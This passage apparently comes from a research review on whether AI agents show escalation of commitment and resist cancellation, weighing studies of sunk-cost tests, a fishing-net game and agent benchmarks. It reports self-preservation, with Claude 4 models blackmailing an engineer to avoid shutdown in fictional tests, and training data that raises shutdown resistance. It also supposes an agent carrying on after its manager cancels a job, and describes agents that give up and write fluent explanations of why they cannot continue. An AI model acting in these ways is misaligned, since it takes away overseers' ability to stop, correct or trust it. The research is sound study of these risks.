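The extra documents made up only about 1 per cent of the text. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the good examples chose badly in 9 per cent of the matching dilemmas, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model trained on the bad examples also ended up choosing badly less often than the ordinary one, so a disposition learned in pretraining doesn't always survive post-training in the form the text would suggest.

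Anthropic's researchers reached a similar conclusion about a larger model. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded this, but found that it became less common as reinforcement learning went on. They concluded that safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat, had not covered such situations, so the model fell back on what pretraining text had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as the role account predicts. Further training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's intended character cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent.

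These tests are about shutdown in general and don't vary how much work the AI has done. They support the idea that models learn from text how machines react to a threat, but not that the reaction grows as the AI puts in more work. Marks and colleagues note that fiction has few characters who are comfortable with being turned off.

### Resistance as a side effect

Training data can also change how a model responds to shutdown even when none of the data is about shutdown. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automatic search for small training sets that read like ordinary assistant data but produce an unrelated behaviour. They collected 6,575 such sets, each with about 150 questions and answers, for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. They searched using a small model, but 72 per cent of the sets also produced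 their behaviour in all five other models tested.

Machine-learning researchers who read the data sets could not reliably predict which behaviours they would produce. In 63 per cent of trials, the researchers named a behaviour that the set did produce, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Only eight of the 64 sets in this exercise came from the search for shutdown resistance, but 67 per cent of the 64 increased it.

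That last figure is less alarming than it sounds. Ye and colleagues think the training mainly made the model more willing to discuss shutdown instead of giving a stock disclaimer. Their definition of resistance includes arguing to stay on, and a manager may also argue against an order before complying with it. The effects were often small, and some disappeared when they repeated the training. Because they searched for such sets deliberately, we can't infer from the number they found how often a developer would create one by accident.

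The cause of an agent's objections to being stopped can be hard to identify, because they could come from training data that has nothing to do with projects, people or finishing tasks. If they do, there is no reason to expect them to grow with the work the agent has done.

### Learning the correction instead of the error

Human text also includes economics textbooks, management advice and many warnings against throwing good money after bad. People who mention sunk costs by name usually advise ignoring them. A model that predicts this text well will learn that advice, and post-training then rewards giving it. Models may therefore have learned the advice better than the tendency to continue a project because of what has already been spent on it.

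Human feedback during post-training could also make a model more prone to escalation. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, argues that models inherit biases from pretraining text and that human raters' own biases then amplify them. A rater who admires determination might prefer an answer that urges a struggling founder to carry on. But the standard advice to ignore sunk costs is so well known that raters probably reward it more often than they punish it.

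Early results lean towards the correction. Bose found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B under any role or wording. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) found that seven models leaned away from escalation, but with only five test questions, the result was not statistically reliable. If models lean that way, they may have overlearned the lesson about sunk costs, and an agent might abandon a project worth finishing because its record mentions a large past cost.

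A model that gives good advice about a described case may not follow it after two days of work on its own project, but one result suggests that training a model to give advice can improve how it acts. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas much like their tests, and bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the AI's values and reasons, it fell to about 3 per cent. They then used a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice, and it fell to about 1 per cent. These were ethical dilemmas, so it remains untested whether training a model to advise managers about sunk costs would change how it runs its own projects.

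Even if an agent learned perfectly to ignore what it has already put into a job, that would not teach it to accept an order to stop. It may still conclude, correctly, that the last tenth is worth finishing, and carry on after its manager has cancelled the job.

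## Tests in which the earlier investment is described to the model

The simplest way to test a language model for escalation is to ask it the questions psychologists have asked people. In a vignette test, researchers describe an earlier investment in the prompt and ask the model what it would do next. They can run the test thousands of times, change one sentence and compare the answers. But the model hasn't done any work on the project, so its answers may not reliably predict how it would treat a long job of its own.

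### Staw's experiment with a language model

Barkett and colleagues ran 6,500 trials in which they gave Staw's two decisions, or one of three variations on them, to o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. In the version closest to the original, the model played the financial executive in half of the trials and made both the $10 million choice and the later $20 million split between the two divisions. In the other half, it played a newly hired executive whose predecessor had made the first choice.

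Staw had students sign the case materials. Barkett and colleagues instead warned the model that senior managers were watching closely and that the executive's job depended on sound judgment.

| Average given to the division chosen first | Staw's students | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Own choice, had done badly | $13.07 million | $4.65 million |
| Someone else's choice, had done badly | $9.43 million | $5.18 million |
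| Own choice, had done well | $9.18 million | $14.41 million |
| Someone else's choice, had done well | $8.35 million | $14.19 million |

Whether the division had done well or badly accounted for about 89 per cent of the variation in the model's answers. In the 500 trials where the model had chosen a division that then did badly, it never gave that division more than $8 million of the $20 million.

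Responsibility also worked in the opposite direction from Staw's finding. After bad results, the responsible executive gave the original division $0.53 million less than the newcomer did, where Staw's responsible students gave $3.64 million more. This could be because of the warning rather than the earlier choice. Only the responsible executive read that the job was at risk, and a model that reads this may try harder to look rigorous. (In Fox and Staw's simulation, insecure jobs made people commit more.)

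Barkett and colleagues also asked the model, in both roles, to split the money according to how much each division would add to future earnings. This comes close to telling it to consider only the divisions' prospects.

The contrast with people is weaker than the table suggests, because Staw's result is hard to replicate. In the failed Polish replication, people also based their decisions on the results, regardless of who had made the first choice. o4-mini looks more like them than like Staw's students, so its failure to escalate here is not much evidence that it lacks a human tendency.

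The number of trials can also mislead. Staw tested 240 different people, while these trials are repeated answers from one model to a few versions of one story. Five hundred answers per version show precisely how o4-mini responds to that story, but they show very little about other models or stories.

### Advising, and deciding in pairs

In the second study, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment alone. The vice president then proposed either to put more money into the same division or to switch to the other one. The table gives Barkett and colleagues' figures for the share of trials in which the model supported the plan.

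| The vice president's plan | After good results | After bad results |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with the same division | 5.6% | 0% |
| Switch to the other division | 85.8% | 12.6% |

They read this as more evidence of sensible cost-benefit reasoning, but the numbers are strange. If they are correct, the model nearly always backed a move away from a division that was succeeding and rarely backed a move away from one that was failing. It did the reverse with its own $20 million. Perhaps some of the answers were miscoded. Even the 0 per cent for reinvesting in a failing division is weaker evidence than it appears, because the model supported few plans of either kind after bad results.

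In the third study, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a division they had chosen, which had done badly. They escalated in 115 of 249 trials (46.2 per cent) when one copy made the decision and the other only advised, and in 249 of 251 (99.2 per cent) when they were peers who decided jointly.

The published averages are inconsistent. The table lists the average share of money going to Consumer Products as 0.462 with an adviser, 0.992 between peers and 0.487 overall. If the first two figures were right, the overall average would be about 0.73, because the two groups were almost the same size. Those two figures repeat the escalation rates as decimals, so they were probably put in that column by mistake. Without the correct figures, we can't tell how much money the peers put into the failing division, only how often their decision counted as escalation.

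If the rates are right, adding a second copy of the model made a large difference even when that copy was only an adviser. When the model acted alone after its own choice had gone badly, it never gave the failing division more than 40 per cent of the money, but a decision-maker with an adviser escalated almost half the time. The conversation may be responsible, because once one copy has argued for staying, its argument is part of the text from which both copies continue. This is the route through the agent's own record. Alternatively, two peers may settle on the first proposal to avoid a disagreement. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could replace the messages with a neutral summary before the final decision, or have the first message argue for switching and see whether the peers switch just as reliably.

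### An executive with stock options

In the last study, Barkett and colleagues gave the model the character of a vice president of finance who has championed one division for more than twenty years. That division is declining while another is gaining momentum. The executive's reputation and job are at risk. He or she is also going through a divorce, has a child's college fees to pay and holds stock options tied to the declining division. Over 2,000 trials, the model gave the declining division an average of 69 per cent of a $50 million budget.

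The stock options make this hard to interpret. Suppose that another $1 million would earn the company $0.7 million in the declining division and $1.3 million in the rising one, so the company should fund the rising one. If the executive's options gain $50,000 from funding the declining division and nothing from funding the other, the executive still does better by funding the declining one. An executive who had joined that morning with the same options would have the same reason to do so. The model may have worked out what its character would want without being influenced by the twenty years of commitment.

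The study also has no control condition. Barkett and colleagues compared the result with an even split, but an unbiased executive wouldn't choose an even split when one division is declining and the other is growing, and neither would a self-interested one. A better comparison would separately vary how long the executive had backed the division and which division the options were tied to. If a long-time champion gave the division more than a newcomer with identical options did, that would be evidence of escalation.

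The prompt also asked for the decision of a leader facing sunk costs. Mentioning sunk costs could cue either the usual advice to ignore them or a story about someone who can't.

The answers were oddly uniform. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61 per cent, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60 per cent. At least a quarter of the trials must therefore have given exactly 64.61 per cent, and at least another quarter exactly 83.60 per cent. The very strong statistical result in the paper mostly reflects one model repeatedly giving the same few answers to one prompt.

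Still, the study shows that o4-mini favours a failing division under some conditions. A developer who had tested the model only with the plain version of Staw's case would not have expected this.

### Questions about sunk costs

Staw's design can't measure a sunk-cost effect, because the amount already spent never varies. Other tests do vary it.

One such test comes from the same set of experiments on gpt-oss-120B as the conformity and framing tests. The model had to decide whether to continue a business project, and the researcher compared its answers with and without a sentence about earlier spending. The twelve versions of the test varied whether the prompt named the psychology study, whether the project was familiar or invented, and whether the model was given no particular character, an agreeable one or a sceptical one. The sentence made no difference to how often the model continued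 in nine versions, and a difference of less than 2 percentage points in the other three. The human effect chosen for comparison was about 35 points.

But the prompts also told the model that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. This may have hidden any sunk-cost effect. In the earlier prospect-theory example, someone who has lost 80 units continues when the chance of success is above 18 per cent, while someone who has lost nothing needs a 40 per cent chance. If both are offered a project with a 5 per cent chance, both will stop, and the experimenter will see no sunk-cost effect even though one of them has it. At 30 per cent, only the person who has lost 80 units would continue.

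However, most of Arkes and Blumer's students wanted to finish their aircraft even though its prospects were also poor, so people can evidently escalate when a project looks hopeless. But the students had to reach that conclusion themselves, whereas the model was given it in the prompt. The result is good evidence that gpt-oss-120B doesn't put more money into a project when it has just read that the project is a bad investment. How it would treat a borderline project is still unknown.

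In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Pagliaro (2026) tested eight models for eleven biases and found that the sunk-cost effect was weak or negligible in all eight. The study also separated the chance variation between repeated answers from the variation between different wordings of the same test. For most of the biases, wording was the larger source of uncertainty. This is another reason for caution about results based on thousands of answers to a single prompt, whether or not they show escalation.

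Older results support the same conclusion, although they come from models that developers have since replaced. For *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, Chen, Kirshner and colleagues began testing ChatGPT in early 2023 and later compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. *AI Thinks Like Us* (2025), a summary from the study's publisher, INFORMS, reports that the models showed human-like biases in nearly half of 18 tests, including overconfidence and a dislike of ambiguity, but did not show the sunk-cost fallacy.

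Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 1,000 management decisions per bias that they generated with GPT-4o. Escalation of commitment had the 21st highest average score, and the biases at the bottom of the ranking were those on which the models leaned the opposite way from people. GPT-4o scored 0.12 for escalation on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.60 for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate. Under the formula used for most of the tests, moving from 6 to 7 on a seven-point scale scores 0.14, so 0.12 is a small shift.

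Malberg and colleagues also tested for the disposition effect, which is investors' tendency to hold on to shares that have lost money and sell those that have gained, and for people's tendency to prefer whatever arrangement is already in place. On average, the models leaned strongly the other way on both and chose change. This resembles o4-mini's readiness to move money out of a failing division. A model that chooses change regardless of a project's prospects could look free of escalation.

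*CogBias* reused these tests on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The information meant to trigger a bias moved their answers by an average of 2.7 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. This average pools sunk costs with 29 other biases, so it doesn't show how large the sunk-cost effect was.

When the prompt included an instruction to think carefully and rely only on objective facts and expected outcomes, accuracy across these judgement tests fell by 4.4 points. On mental accounting, the habit of keeping money in separate mental pots, it fell from 33.4 to 16.8 per cent. "Accurate" here means matching the answer the model gives without the trigger, so an instruction that changed the model's answers for some other reason would also lower the score. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a developer can remove escalation by telling the model to be rational.

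By contrast, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found in *Behavioral Economics of AI* that telling models to decide rationally reduced biases. They also found that as models become larger or more advanced, their answers to questions of preference become more human-like, while advanced models often answer questions of belief rationally. Deciding whether to continue a failing project involves both a belief about how likely it is to succeed and a preference about accepting a sure loss. A newer model might therefore judge the chances better but be more reluctant to write off a loss. We can't assume that a weak sunk-cost effect in a model from 2023 or 2025 will still be weak in its successors.

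### Models that have read the textbook

In all these tests, the model may recognise the original experiment, a problem that experiments on people mostly avoid. Textbooks, lecture notes and management articles describe the experiments by Staw and by Arkes and Blumer, along with their results and the lesson readers should draw. Barkett and colleagues kept the names of Staw's two divisions, his sums of money and his dates of 1967 and 1972, so a model that had read about the experiment would have many details to recognise.

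A model that recognizes the test might follow the textbook's advice and drop the project, or it might keep funding it like the people in the textbook. If it stops, we can't tell whether it ignores sunk costs in general or has only learned what to say when asked about them. If it continues, we can't tell whether it has the bias or is reproducing a famous result.

The conformity test on gpt-oss-120B is an example of the second problem. The model went along with a group's wrong answer about the length of a line only when the prompt named the experiment. In some of those replies, it identified the correct line but wrote that it would follow the group anyway. It had judged the lines correctly and was giving the answer that participants in that experiment are famous for giving.

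Llama 3.3 70B seems to have relied on memory of the particular task. When the prompt named the experiment and included an agreeable character, the model followed the group in 46 per cent of trials that used the textbook lines. The rate fell to 4 per cent when the researcher replaced the lines with strings of invented symbols.

People can know that they should ignore sunk costs and still show the effect, because knowing the rule is different from feeling the pull of money already spent. A model answering a vignette may only have to produce the right kind of text, so knowing the rule could be enough for it to avoid the effect.

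A model may still recognise a standard question after its story is changed. Chen and colleagues used each question in its standard wording and in two business versions. In one of their other tests, an outbreak expected to kill 600 people becomes expected demand for 600 units of stock, but the options still involve 200, 400 and a one-third chance, so a model could recognise the puzzle from its numbers alone.

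Inventing everything about a project creates another problem. In an anchoring test, gpt-oss-120B ignored a misleading number when asked about a fact it knew, but when asked about an invented quantity, it gave an estimate almost exactly equal to the misleading number. That number was the only information the model had, so relying on it may not have been a bias. A large past investment in an invented project could work in the same way. If the prompt includes little else about the project, a company's $9 million investment is some evidence that the project is promising, and a sensible reader might give it some weight.

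A better test varies whether continuing or stopping is correct. The four cases used earlier to define escalation do this. The result is worth 3 units, the team has already spent either 0 or 8, and finishing costs either 2 or 4 more. A model that escalates will wrongly continue when the team has spent 8 and finishing costs 4. A model that has only learned to stop when it sees a sunk cost will wrongly stop when the team has spent 8 and finishing costs 2. A model that compares the remaining cost with the expected result will get all four cases right. The test on gpt-oss-120B included only projects that were better abandoned, so it could not have distinguished the last two kinds of model.

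A capable model will simply subtract figures this simple, so the project's prospects need to be uncertain enough to require judgement. An experimenter could give the model mixed reports from engineers and customers, keep these identical across versions, and change only the amount already spent. Nothing in the prompt should indicate which choice is better.

### Imitation and role-playing

Models mostly don't show the human pattern of escalation when asked a plain question about a failing project, although they should if they simply imitated people. o4-mini moved money away from its own bad choices, and the sunk-cost effect was weak or absent in the other models tested for it separately. This is evidence against today's assistants having a strong, general habit of escalation that appears whenever they read about past spending.

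These models may still have learned a tendency to escalate during pretraining. They had all been through post-training, which rewards giving the standard advice about sunk costs. Post-training could have removed the tendency, or the tendency could remain but stay hidden in conversations where that advice is the obvious reply. Giving the same vignettes to a pretrained model and to the assistant made from it would help to decide between these possibilities. If only the pretrained model escalated, that would support the third premise of the argument and make the fourth look weaker.

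The role-playing route has more support, since the one very large effect in a single model appeared when the model was given a detailed character with a great deal to lose. That character also stood to gain financially from the failing division, so the result is only suggestive. In the gpt-oss-120B test, giving the model an agreeable or sceptical character made no difference to the sunk-cost result, although both descriptions changed its behaviour in the conformity and framing tests. But neither description gave the character any history with the project, so neither gave the model more reason to defend an old investment than it would have had without a character.

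Developers often give an agent a role, such as lead engineer for a system. If role-playing causes escalation, a sentence saying that the agent designed the system and has defended it for years could make the agent more persistent before it has done any work. A developer could check by removing that sentence and keeping the task, budget and forecasts the same.

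## Tests in which the investment is the model's own work

Models mostly showed little or no sunk-cost effect when researchers described an earlier investment to them, but those models had only read about somebody's money. An agent two days into a job can see a record of its own choices, and if it drops the job, it throws away its own work. Several experiments come closer to this situation by having a model build something up over many steps. The stakes are still only points or benchmark scores, but the model can lose its own progress and has to act on its choice.

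### The fishing-net game

In *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024), 30 people played a game in which they filled nets with crab, octopus or fish. In each round the game offered a quantity of each animal, and the player took one. A net could hold only one kind, so a player who switched animals lost everything already in the net. A full net earned 25 pence and an unfinished one earned nothing. The quantities offered drifted a little from round to round, and each also had a 10 per cent chance of jumping up and a 10 per cent chance of jumping down. Players had 300 rounds in the main session, so wasting rounds meant filling fewer nets.

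Suppose the net holds 33 and the player has taken 5.3 crab in each of three rounds, making 15.9. The crab offer then drops to 2 and the octopus offer jumps to 12. If the offers stay there, the player can work out how long each choice would take:

Crab: (33 − 15.9) ÷ 2 = 8.55, so nine more rounds

Octopus: 33 ÷ 12 = 2.75, so three rounds

The player should throw the crab away and save six rounds. If the net already held 29 crab, the player would need only 4 more. Those would take two rounds, so the player should stay with crab. The crab already caught should affect the decision only by reducing the number left to catch.

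The real decision is harder because the offers keep changing, and crab might recover in the next round. Holton and colleagues wrote a program that simulates many possible futures and picks the animal that fills the net fastest on average. The program also calculates a value for switching, which is above zero when switching is better. Each person's score is the value at which they were equally likely to switch or stay. A perfect player would score 0, a positive score means the player stays too long, and a negative score means the player switches too soon.

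People stayed with the animal they were collecting for too long, and they became more reluctant to switch as the net filled, even after the program had allowed for the smaller amount left to catch. Holton and colleagues think attention explains much of this. As people got closer to a full net, better offers for other animals lost more influence on their choices than falls in their own animal's offer did. In a separate memory task, people also better remembered where the animal they were collecting had appeared on a screen. Those with the largest memory advantage for that animal tended to be the most persistent in the game.

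Five patients with damage to a region at the front of the brain persisted less and filled nets faster than patients with damage elsewhere. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that overcommitment slowed the other players down. If people persist because they stop noticing alternatives, they may not be thinking about their past effort at all.

### How language models played it

In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) turned the game into text and had five models play it 40 times each. The prompt listed the model's earlier choices and the current contents of its net. Four of the models were general-purpose. The fifth was Centaur, which its developers had trained further on data from psychology experiments.

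| Player | Persistence score (0 is best) | Average nets filled | Picked the best alternative after leaving a poor option |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

The table leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it switched too rarely for Molinaro and colleagues to calculate a score. It switched once in each of 10 runs and not at all in the other 30.

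Three of the models therefore persisted too long, as people do. Gemini's and Qwen's scores did not differ significantly from the human score, while GPT-5 was more reluctant to switch than people were. These results are clearer evidence of human-like persistence than those from tests that only described an investment. The persistence reduced performance only slightly, since GPT-5 filled about two fewer nets than the average person. The prompt's wording may have contributed to the persistence, because it warned in capital letters that a player who switches loses all the seafood in the net.

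A model and people can get similar scores for different reasons. Qwen scored close to people but filled fewer nets, partly because it was worse at choosing a new animal. Molinaro and colleagues think its apparent match with people came from generally poor play.

The game also can't separate a sunk-cost effect from a completion effect. The program accounts for how much is left to catch, so a positive score isn't just a sensible response to a nearly full net. But a player might stay too long either because a full net is close or because throwing away the catch seems wasteful. Both motives would have the same effect in this game, because the amount caught is also the measure of progress.

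Claude's behaviour probably has a simpler explanation than commitment to its investment, such as a tendency to repeat its last answer or pick the first option. In their main experiment, Molinaro and colleagues had models choose which of six potions to brew and then guess the ingredients. Every attempt started with an empty flask, so a model that changed potion lost no accumulated ingredients. Claude still chose the same potion as in the previous round 93 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for people, although only 7 per cent of its attempts succeeded. In every run, it most often chose the potion at the top of the list. The order changed each round in the fishing game, so Claude can't have been choosing by position there, but it may still have been repeating its last answer. Checking which animal it chose just after filling a net, when it had nothing to lose by switching, would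 help test this.

A newer model, GPT-5.4, played the potion game through a web page, as people had. It also stayed with the same potion 84 per cent of the time, and it succeeded in 27 per cent of attempts. Molinaro and colleagues found that it tended to repeat both potions and ingredients whether or not they had worked.

Centaur's result is some evidence against the imitation route. If training on human choices were enough to pass on the bias, Centaur should have been the most likely of the five to show it, but it switched too early. However, Centaur played badly in general and often gave answers that weren't among the options, so Molinaro and colleagues had to ask again. A player choosing at random would change animal in two rounds out of three and would also get a negative score. Centaur was better than random at picking a new animal, but its erratic play could still have hidden a tendency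 to persist.

Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people on all three measures, as the imitation route predicts. However, Holton and colleagues had published their data, so Gemini may have learned from records of this game. The match would be more convincing if Gemini, like people, became more biased as the net filled, but the three measures in the table don't test this.

The general-purpose models in the table all have successors now. Their scores are a poor guide to how a new model would play, because they differed so much even among models from about the same time.

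### Attachment to an earlier answer

Other experiments test whether a model becomes attached to something simply because it chose or wrote it. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with a version of the essay experiments that psychologists use to study dissonance. The model wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a neutral one about the normal distribution. The researchers then told it to ignore the essay and give its true views when rating Putin as a leader.

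The second of two studies had 900 runs. In half the prompts, the model was ordered to write a particular essay. In the other half, it was told that it could choose freely, but that one kind of essay would be more useful. The table shows the model's average rating of Putin in standard deviations, where higher is more favourable.

| Essay | Ordered | Supposedly free choice |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
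| Neutral | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the essays for and against was 1.76 when the model was told which to write and 2.32 when it had supposedly chosen, so about three-quarters of the effect appeared without any choice. Lehr and colleagues accept that this part may arise because the model is continuing from text that includes the essay. They argue that the extra effect of choice needs another explanation, and suggest that GPT-4o has something that works like a human sense of self. Differences in the essays' quality, as rated by a second model, did not account for the effect.

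Cummins and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They found that an essay shifted GPT-4o's ratings whether or not GPT-4o had written it, which suggests that the model was responding to the content of the prompt. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they had claimed only that the model mimics dissonance, and they offered new data that they say invalidate the criticism.

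The effect of choice is separate from the effect of authorship, so the criticism does not fully explain it, but ordinary text prediction might. People who freely choose to write in praise of a politician are more likely to mean it than people who are ordered to. A model that has learned this should predict a more favourable rating after a free choice, even if it has no self-image to protect. Marks and colleagues explained the insecure-code experiments in a similar way.

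GPT-4o also showed an effect of choice that the 39-laboratory replication did not find in people. Its behaviour is closer to the textbook account of dissonance than to what the replication found, as we might expect from a model that had learned about dissonance by reading.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, and then tended not to change it. They asked a model for an answer and later asked how confident it was, with no memory of its first reply. This method wouldn't work with people, who can't forget an answer on request.

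An agent that overrates an approach because it chose it could escalate even if it ignored sunk costs completely. Suppose finishing a job costs 4 units and success is worth 10. If the chance of success is 30 per cent, the expected benefit is 3, which is less than the cost, so the agent should stop. If having chosen the approach raises the agent's estimate to 50 per cent, the expected benefit appears to be 5, so it continues. The agent would mention only future costs and benefits in its reasoning. Arkes and Blumer's students may have made a milder version of this mistake, since those who had already invested in the aircraft thought it more likely to succeed.

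The same models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. An agent with both tendencies might persist with a poor plan while working alone but offer other people little resistance, dropping even a good plan as soon as somebody objected.

### Agents that keep going

On longer tasks, agents often continue with an approach that isn't working. In *UltraHorizon*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents artificial worlds with hidden rules to discover, such as how an alien species inherits its traits. They observed agents fixing on their early assumptions or habits and failing to adjust, a problem they call in-context locking.

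In one run, an agent using DeepSeek-V3 spent dozens of steps crossing blue organisms with white ones, getting similar results and writing nearly identical notes. The notes give little support for reading this as a refusal to abandon a failing line of research. Between messages 28 and 42, the agent repeatedly justified the next cross as a way to learn more about how colour is inherited, and didn't give the work already done as a reason to continue.

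Luo and colleagues also found that GLM-4.5's next words became more predictable as a run went on, until shortly before the end. An agent stuck in a habit would produce this pattern, but so would one that had worked out the rules or wrote all its notes in the same format.

The rules of the test may also cause some of the looping. In one setting, agents had to complete a fixed number of experiments before submitting an answer, and DeepSeek-V3 made about 71 tool calls per run in the alien laboratory. When it could submit at any time, it made about 12, and its score rose slightly. A model reluctant to abandon its work would not have stopped so soon. DeepSeek-V3 may have repeated experiments in the first setting because it ran out of ideas before reaching the required number.

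Luo and colleagues had some success with GLM-4.5 on long runs by clearing the agent's record when it became too long and having the agent continue from its own notes. If an agent repeats itself because its record is full of similar actions, removing them should help. But a shorter record also makes important facts easier to find, so we can't tell from the improvement how much of the problem was repetition.

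In *OdysseyArena* (2026), Xu, Yan and colleagues examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview in similar worlds with hidden rules. In 13, the agent repeated invalid actions despite clear feedback that they had failed. In 38, it settled on a poor strategy without exploring enough. Some runs had both faults. Sunk costs don't easily explain the invalid actions, because an action that fails produces no progress to protect.

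The prompts also make self-justification less likely, because Xu and colleagues removed the agent's past reasoning to save space, keeping its past actions and the feedback. In one world, the agent has to turn on lights linked by hidden rules. The leading models succeeded there almost every time once they had the rules, so their main difficulty in that world seems to have been working them out.

*The Autonomous Sunk-Cost Fallacy* (2026), published on the repository Zenodo, uses the name of the human bias for a different failure, in which a model keeps working after performance has stopped improving. Thirteen models worked unsupervised on machine-learning systems, with generous limits on how long they could continue. Leading commercial models and locally run general-purpose models often kept working past the plateau, while newer models trained to write code and follow instructions were better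 at recognising it and stopping.

An agent may keep working after its progress stalls because its training rewarded results without penalizing extra steps. Such an agent might keep trying whether it had made five attempts or five hundred, so persistence alone is weak evidence of a sunk-cost effect. It would be better evidence if the agent became more reluctant to stop as it made more attempts, even though its chance of success stayed the same.

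The difference between model types suggests that training affects when agents stop. Code models may have learned to recognize when another attempt is unlikely to help, or they may be quicker to declare a task finished.

### Agents that give up

Other agents stop too early. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 47 office, shopping and finance tasks in simulated software with more than 300 tools. Some tools failed at random, as real ones do, and a sensible agent would try again or find another way. The models often treated a temporary error as fatal and gave up, which Li and colleagues call strategic defeatism.

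The problem was most noticeable in OpenAI's model, which the paper calls GPT-5 in some places and GPT-5.1 in others. It succeeded at 19 per cent of the tasks, compared with 55 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and 94 per cent for people. It averaged 2.6 valid tool calls per task, while Gemini 3 Flash and people each averaged about 10. When it hit an error, it often wrote a fluent explanation of why it couldn't continue instead of looking for a way round the error.

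GPT-5 was more persistent than people in the fishing game, but a closely related model, possibly the same one, seemed to give up too easily in the office tasks. These models therefore probably don't have a single general tendency to persist. Continuing in the fishing game only required naming the same animal again, while continuing in the office tasks required finding a new way forward, which was harder than stopping.

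The office tasks don't rule out escalation, because the model usually gave up before it had done much work. A researcher could make the same temporary error occur at the second tool call in some runs and the twentieth in others, with the same steps left to do. If the model gave up less often after twenty calls, that would suggest escalation. The simulated software already lets researchers control when tools fail, so the test would need only a fairly small change.

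### Telling sunk-cost reasoning from repetition

An agent that keeps doing the same thing may be unwilling to waste its earlier work, may be copying the pattern in its record, or may not have noticed that anything is wrong. These explanations predict different responses to a change in the task.

| Why the agent continues | Changing course would lose no progress | A neutral summary replaces the record | A message states plainly that the approach has failed |
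|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk-cost reasoning | It changes course | It continues | It may continue |
| Simple repetition | It continues | It is less likely to continue | It may continue |
| Failure to notice an error | It continues | It depends whether the summary mentions the error | It changes course |

Repetition seems the best explanation for Gemini 3 Pro Preview's invalid actions. It had no progress to lose, and it had already received feedback that the actions didn't work, though it may not have taken that in. Claude Sonnet 4.5's persistence with one potion also looks like repetition. DeepSeek-V3 might have changed course if somebody had pointed out that its experiments were no longer producing anything new.

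GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the fishing game are better candidates for sunk-cost reasoning. They did switch animals, but needed a better offer to do so than a perfect player would. When they switched, they nearly always picked the best option, so they were neither stuck nor unaware of the alternatives. Even so, GPT-5 may have a general preference for whatever has been working. In the potion game, it usually found one recipe that succeeded and brewed it repeatedly, although it had no accumulated ingredients to protect.

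An agent's written reasoning can provide a clue to why it persists, especially if the agent writes that it has come too far to change. This evidence isn't decisive, because a model can give a familiar justification for a choice it would have made anyway. An agent can also persist too long with a plan without mentioning its past work, as an overconfident agent would.

Changing the agent's history is a better test, and it is much easier with a model than with a person. A researcher could start the fishing game in the middle, with 20 crab in a net that holds 33 and the same offers in every version. The record would show that the model caught the crab in four rounds in one version and ten in another, but it would have to imply the same future offers in both. If the model were more reluctant to switch after ten rounds, nearness to completion couldn't explain it, because the net would be equally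 full in both versions.

The longer record would also repeat the word "crab" more often, so a third version should instead state in one sentence that the catch took ten rounds. If the model then became willing to switch, the repetitions had probably kept it fishing for crab. In a fourth version, that sentence would say that another player had filled the net before leaving the game. If the model stayed longer with its own catch than with an inherited one, its behavior would resemble the pattern Staw found in students who had made the first decision themselves.

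## How far the human evidence carries over to an agent being cancelled

People defend failing projects because of things they remember, own or owe to others. An agent has far fewer of these, and any that build up over two days of work are in its record, its prompt, or the files and systems it has changed. An operator can clear the record, rewrite the prompt or pass the work to another copy of the model. Each of these steps removes some possible causes of resistance but not others.

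If another copy of the agent takes over with the same prompt and the full record, it continues from the same text as the original, so it should be just as attached to the project. A new human manager, by contrast, has no memory of choosing the project. To give an agent a similar fresh start, the operator has to leave out the record and hand over only the files and a short summary.

### The human causes and their counterparts

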